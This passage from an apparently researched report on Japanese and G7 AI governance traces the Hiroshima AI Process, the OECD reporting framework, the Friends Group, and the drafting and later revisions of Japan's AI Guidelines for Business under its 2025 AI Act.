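One reply is that the G7 meant the Code to come before law and never presented it as a substitute. Organisations are to follow it while governments work out more lasting and detailed rules, and the G7 can revise it as the technology changes. Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo, who has advised the Japanese government, defends the process in the conference abstract *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. Takemi argues that summit declarations alone rarely produce lasting cooperation, and that questionnaires, consultations and reports helped the participants build a shared vocabulary and comparable practices.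 Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, also see the framework as a promising sign of international alignment.

The reply is convincing for 2023, because the EU was completing a binding law while Japan preferred guidelines, and the G7 could hardly have agreed on common legislation in seven months. It is a weaker defence of the Code in later years, when the Code's value depends on whether outsiders can see what companies do under it.

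### Reporting to the OECD

The Code includes a promise to develop monitoring tools. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to work out how to monitor voluntary use of the Code (British government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, and the OECD opened the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025.

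Participating organisations answer questions about how they manage risk, test and secure their systems, and identify AI-generated content, among other topics. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name. Thirteen companies committed to taking part at the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies, among them NEC, NTT and Fujitsu.

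The first reports appeared in April 2025. MIC's *Reporting Framework* page counts 19, while CAIDP names 17 organisations in the first wave, seven of them Japanese. They range from OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives a total of 25 reports for the first round. This is a small number for a worldwide scheme, though the participants include several of the companies that build the most capable models.

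An OECD working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed submissions from 20 organisations. In announcing the results, the OECD (2025) reported that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how models behave. The organisations took part voluntarily and chose what to report about themselves, so the findings are better evidence of what companies are willing to disclose than of how safe their systems are.

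The reports were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, noted that they varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. Hersey also observed that organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they governed AI, which gives some support to the view that binding law has more effect than a code. However, Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, concluded that preparing the reports had been useful to companies internally and in their dealings with others.

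According to a disclaimer on the OECD site, taking part in the process does not amount to compliance with any other framework or count as equivalent to it. The process has therefore not yet delivered interoperability in practice.

The OECD released version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new version is simpler, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and takes account of AI agents. It has separate questions for those who develop models, build applications on them, or put AI into use (OECD, 2026). Hiroshi Nakagawa had complained to the Promotion Council in June 2023 that the debate neglected companies that build on other companies' models, and the framework now includes questions for them.

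More than fifty organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 when it came out. They include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, as well as many smaller firms. Google and Anthropic reported in the first round but are not on the list. This does not show that they have withdrawn, since organisations can submit a report at any time. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for reports to be included in its next review.

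The G7 has continued to address the most capable AI systems. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 and issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI, which mentions a specialist high-level group as one option. 春夏冬 (2026) reported the outcome for a Japanese news site in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

### The Friends Group

Iida had proposed extending the process beyond the G7 in June 2023. Prime Minister Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for this purpose in May 2024, on the sidelines of an OECD ministerial meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported that more than 49 countries and regions had joined at the start. At the group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025, Japan added a Partners' Community for companies and other organisations, with 16 founding members.

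A senior MIC official told the Promotion Council on 12 March 2026 that 65 countries and bodies and 38 private organisations supported the process, according to the minutes of the Council's 32nd meeting (2026). *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), the ministry's account of a meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, gives the group's size as 66 countries and regions. Thirty-four of them attended, and nine sent ministers. At the meeting, the World Bank announced an AI academy to train people in the Global South and elsewhere.

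The members also adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's Action Plan (2026) for the following year. In it, Singapore and MIC commit to comparing the Code point by point with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). This could show companies how much of their work under one text also meets the other. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Other entries mostly describe what organisations were already doing. Autodesk, for example, lists the principles and "transparency cards" it has already published for its products, and the telecommunications company KDDI lists its existing website on AI security.

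## The draft AI Guidelines for Business, the Council's main product of 2023

The Promotion Council appears to have published no annual report for 2023. MIC's press release of July 2022 lists reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022, and there is no sign of a later one. The guidelines became the Council's main work in 2023. Ogura's slides for the cloud industry conference that September describe the Council as "restarting" in June to discuss revising and merging the guidelines, which suggests that it had been inactive and was not preparing a report.

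The draft AI Guidelines for Business, which the Council reviewed on 20 December, is the best source on the Council's work that year. Two ministries wrote it jointly, so it does not show what the Council alone thought of generative AI.

### From five roles to three

MIC did not publish the outline that members saw in June, but Ogura's slides reproduce the September version. After an introduction to AI and a part on governance, it had separate parts for five kinds of business:

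1. those that develop AI algorithms;
2. those that train AI;
3. those that build AI into systems and services;
4. those that run services using AI;
5. those that use AI in their work.

Some entries were still open questions. The drafters had yet to decide, for example, whether companies that train AI should disclose their training data.

The AI Strategy Council discussed the outline on 8 September. One member warned that following the older guidelines too closely would produce a repetitive patchwork, and asked for a short text that took account of newer foreign work, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Another doubted the value of publishing whole algorithms, since it was unclear who would read them, and suggested that the government set standard items for disclosure. A third said that people in some industries wanted to use AI but feared a public backlash,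 so simple advice on acceptable uses would help them more than regulation. According to the minutes, the MIC minister, Matsumoto, said the drafters would also consider how the Japanese wording would sound in English.

Members also asked what would happen if a company did not follow the guidelines. Officials brought a paper on compliance to the next meeting, on 7 November, which mentioned certification and outside audits. According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Council's sixth meeting (2023), one member warned that audits might not be able to deal with bias, and that an AI system that keeps learning may change after the audit. A certificate could then give people a false sense of security.

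Another member said the line between developers, providers and users was becoming harder to draw. A company that connects several AI services and passes the result to its customers may become a provider without noticing. The December draft nevertheless reduced the five roles to three. METI's slides on version 1.0 explain them as follows:

- An AI developer collects and prepares data, then trains and tests a model.
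- An AI provider builds the model into a system or service and supplies it.
- An AI user operates the system or uses the service in its business.

One company can have several roles. In one METI example, a company's development department builds a tool to help screen job applications, its systems and staff development departments provide it, and recruiters across the group use it. The applicants are "non-business users", who have no duties under the guidelines, though the tool may affect their careers.

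Companies that only supply data are also outside the guidelines. Takafumi Ochiai asked in June for a broad category of data providers, but version 1.0 makes those who receive or collect the data responsible for handling it. This is simpler for companies to apply, but it gives a data supplier little reason to check the data it sells.

Between September and December, the ministries asked experts several times for comments on the outline, according to a government background paper. The Promotion Council then reviewed the full draft on the afternoon of 20 December. At nine the next morning, the ministries reported it to the AI Strategy Council at a 25-minute meeting attended by Prime Minister Kishida, according to the minutes. This left little time to act on the comments Promotion Council members had made the day before, but those comments could still affect the final version because a public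 consultation and another joint meeting were to follow.

### How three guidelines became one

MIC and METI ran the project as a joint secretariat. MIC consulted the Promotion Council and the AI Governance Review Group, while METI consulted a study group led by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo. Both ministries' bodies had working groups. In November, METI's minister said the whole network included more than 100 experts. By March 2024, the secretariat included two consulting firms, PwC for MIC and Boston Consulting Group for METI.

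The parts of the finished text still reflect this division, as the official overview of version 1.0 shows:

| Part | Subject | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2A and 2B | Basic philosophy and principles | The government's 2019 social principles and the OECD's AI principles |
| 2C and 3 to 5 | Common principles and duties for each role | MIC's 2017 and 2019 guidelines, among others |
| 2D and some of 3 | Advanced AI systems | The Hiroshima AI Process documents |
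| 2E | AI governance within a company | METI's 2022 guidelines |

The draft is less of a patchwork than one member had feared in September, because a company can read the common principles and then the part for its own role. To keep the main text short, the drafters limited it to aims and duties and put practical methods in a long annex.

The draft sets out ten common principles. Each business should carry out seven of them itself: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Under transparency, for example, a company should, within reasonable limits, tell the people concerned that it is using AI and what the system can and cannot do. Businesses should work with the rest of society on the other three principles: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

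Controllability, or keeping control of a system, was one of the nine principles in MIC's 2017 draft for developers. The September outline still mentioned it, but it is not among the ten headings in the draft Guidelines. Some of its substance may be covered under safety and human-centredness.

METI contributed a management cycle in which a company analyses its circumstances and risks, sets goals, designs a system for managing AI, operates it, evaluates the results and starts again. The effort should match the size and likelihood of the risk. The annex contains invented examples and accounts of five real companies.

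Generative AI does not have a separate part. The annex instead lists seven risks that it has made more prominent:

- leaks of confidential information;
- "hallucinations", or plausible but false answers;
- people accepting false information without question;
- disputes over copyright;
- services that may intrude on work reserved for licensed professions;
- misuse, such as fraud;
- the repetition of bias in existing information.

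The main risks METI lists are mostly problems an ordinary company could meet when it uses a chatbot. The list does not include models that copy themselves or help with making weapons. Both appear in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the guidelines direct developers of the most advanced systems to follow.

Part 2D contains the twelve Hiroshima principles. Businesses that deal with advanced AI should follow the first eleven as far as these suit their role, and the twelfth, on responsible use, whatever their role. MIC had planned in September to release the draft only after the G7 ministers had reported, so the drafters could include the version for all AI actors.

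### Labelling AI-generated content: an example

The draft guidelines include the G7 Code of Conduct's action on content provenance as item VII of part 2D. The item keeps the call for watermarks or similar techniques where technically feasible. The drafters adapted the G7 wording to their own categories, so the techniques should let "AI users" and "non-business users" recognise AI-generated content.

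Suppose one company develops an advanced image model, a second uses it to offer an advertising service, and a shop uses the service to make a poster. The developer has the clearest task. It should build in a watermark or similar technique if feasible, and follow the more detailed action in the Code.

The provider should apply item VII "within an appropriate scope". METI's summary of providers' duties includes telling users that the service uses AI, explaining proper and improper uses, and setting terms of service. It does not explain what "an appropriate scope" means for watermarks. A provider could reasonably conclude that it should leave the developer's watermark in place, but the summary contains no such instruction.

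The shop should also apply item VII as far as appropriate, though the item would not apply if the model were not an advanced system. Its more specific duties are to follow the provider's terms, use the service as intended and take responsibility for how it uses the output. The general principle of transparency may lead it to tell customers that AI made the poster, but METI's summary does not explicitly require a label.

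The duty therefore becomes vaguer as the image moves closer to the public. This is understandable because the developer is best placed to add a watermark, but the watermark is of little use if a later company removes it. The dispute continued after the guidelines came out. In December 2025 the government consulted the public on a broader AI guideline, under which businesses would introduce technology to identify AI output "as necessary". The official summary of responses includes a demand to make this mandatory.

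### Public comment and the joint meeting of 14 March 2024

The ministries held a public consultation on the draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024. According to their published results, they received 441 opinions from 47 companies and organisations, and 3,506 from individuals. The organisations included Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, Fujitsu, Keidanren and the US Chamber of Commerce, as well as publishers, record companies and an association of consumer advisers.

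The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, wanted the ministries to consider whether the text promoted the use of AI or hindered industry through excessive regulation. In its comment, it reserved its final opinion and passed on points from its members. It also noted that the guidelines were not legally binding in principle, yet included matters that the law already required.

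Many individuals seem to have written about art and copyright. At the joint meeting on 14 March, a member named Matsumoto noted that one person hoped AI would help would-be creators who could not hire assistants, while others wanted generative AI banned. Watanabe referred to a separate copyright consultation by the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which had drawn about 24,000 comments, and to an explanation that some of these had also affected the guidelines debate. The total of almost 4,000 comments is therefore a sign of public concern about generative AI, but a poor measure of opinion on the guidelines.

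The Promotion Council, the Review Group and METI's study group met jointly in March to examine the revised text. The minutes of the Council's 27th meeting (2024) give members' remarks by name.

Yoshinaga, from METI's group, had often heard companies complain that the guidelines contained too many demands. Yoshinaga replied that the guidelines were soft law and that the cases and checklist items were only examples. In Yoshinaga's view, companies should start with what they could manage and add to the guidelines where they fell short. Tachibana, a METI official, added that the annex now applied the guidelines step by step to an AI recruitment tool, and that this would help companies see which items mattered most to them. Funayama, who spoke for start-ups, welcomed the many examples and checklists.

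Yoshinaga's answer works for the annex, but less well for the main text, where many items are worded as things a business "should" do. A small company may struggle to tell which of them it can safely leave out. The ministries relaxed the documentation requirement after the consultation. When a member asked whether research notes or papers could count as documentation, Ogura replied that the ministries had changed the wording to show that companies only had to make the information visible, not produce paper documents.

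Shimamura, of the Review Group, said that under soft law a company with high-risk AI can ignore the guidelines, and wanted an incentive similar to METI's certification for companies that modernise with digital technology. Nobuhiro Endo of NEC suggested letting companies declare publicly that they developed AI in line with the guidelines. Watanabe called incentives very important in closing, but the minutes contain no reply from officials on the subject.

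Several members wanted frequent revisions. Shimamura asked the ministries to specify a definite revision cycle, and Ichikawa proposed letting private bodies revise annexes or write guidelines for particular industries. Toshiya Jitsuzumi supported a permanent structure that could also gather information abroad. Tachibana promised only to keep considering the matter.

Susumu Hirano, the Review Group's chair, had told international meetings that soft law worked in Japan, citing people who wore masks during the pandemic without being forced to. He now said that companies would have to provide evidence that it also worked for AI by following the guidelines voluntarily. The members then left the remaining changes to Osamu Sudo and Watanabe.

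### Later versions

The ministries had aimed to finish in March, but they published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024, after presenting it to the AI Strategy Council. A minor update, version 1.01, followed on 22 November, according to MIC's work plan for the Council, *令和６年度 AIネットワーク社会推進会議・AIガバナンス検討会 活動について* (2024). Version 1.1 came out in March 2025. Shimamura had requested a definite update cycle. According to METI's slides of July 2025, the ministries update the guidelines about once or twice a year but have not fixed a frequency.

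The Council and the Review Group discussed version 1.2 on 12 March 2026, and officials planned to publish it that month. According to the minutes, the main additions cover AI agents and physical AI, which acts on the world through machines such as robots and cars. The ministries also clarified the definition of a developer and prepared a user guide and a chatbot to help readers navigate the text. Sudo complained that the guidelines were getting long and wanted a short booklet as well.

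Hiroshi Nakagawa asked at the meeting who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Someone who uses an agent privately may harm another person or bear the loss themselves, whereas a company's agent may cause a misunderstanding with a customer or supplier. Ochiai expected agents to involve more companies in each service and wanted the guidelines to warn of this. A survey by the AI Governance Association, an industry body, suggests that companies already struggle to keep track of their partners' use of AI. About 90 per cent of the 47 companies that gave valid answers did not know whether their outside partners were using it.

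Soichiro Kozuka argued that the guidelines could help developers who feared civil or criminal liability, for instance after an accident with a self-driving car. Both generally depend on negligence, and he thought a developer who had followed socially accepted steps should not be found negligent. He wanted the ministries to present the developers' part of the guidelines as those steps. Hirano agreed that the steps could become the general standard society used to judge developers.

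This answers the 2024 complaint differently. If courts took the same view, following the guidelines would protect a company, and ignoring them could count against it. Items that Yoshinaga had described as examples would then matter more than the drafters intended. This is still only a prediction because, as Hirano also acknowledged, there was little case law on AI.

### The guidelines under the AI Act

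Japan's first general AI law is the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies (Act No. 53 of 2025). Under Article 7, businesses that use AI "must cooperate" with government policy, while citizens and research institutions need only "endeavour to cooperate". The government has told parliament that businesses also have only a duty of effort, but Hirano considers their duty clearly heavier because the wording differs. Article 13 provides for a national guideline, and Hirano said the AI Guidelines for Business had a very important role within it.

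The national guideline is also voluntary. Its December 2025 draft set no single definition or absolute standard of appropriate AI, and left businesses to decide on measures that suited their systems and their role in society. The Japan Association of New Economy supported this approach, but objected that the government had allowed only about a week for comments. The ministries had allowed 31 days in 2024. The shorter consultation drew 377 opinions, less than a tenth of the 2024 total.

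Many other jurisdictions also rely on soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no developer of the most capable models but still influence how people use them. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

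Companies had three guidelines to consult before 2023, and even after these were merged, they could again find the advice spread over several documents. By January 2026 the government was drafting a separate code on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI, under which companies would either comply or explain why they did not. The Japan Association of New Economy asked which article of the AI Act the code was based on, and wanted companies to be able to use their existing corporate reports instead of a new format. METI was also preparing guidance on civil liability.

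The number of businesses that follow the guidelines is still uncertain. Officials presented a survey on awareness and use at the March 2026 meeting, but the minutes include no figures. Jitsuzumi warned against reading too much into the results, because the survey had gone mainly to companies that regularly received the guidelines directly. Ideally all of these companies would be using the guidelines, he said, so the results showed that use still fell short. Fujimoto, an MIC official, accepted the criticism and said the ministry had surveyed IT-related industry associations, which probably raised reported awareness, and hoped to include other industries the following year. Awareness was lower among local governments, which the guidelines also cover.
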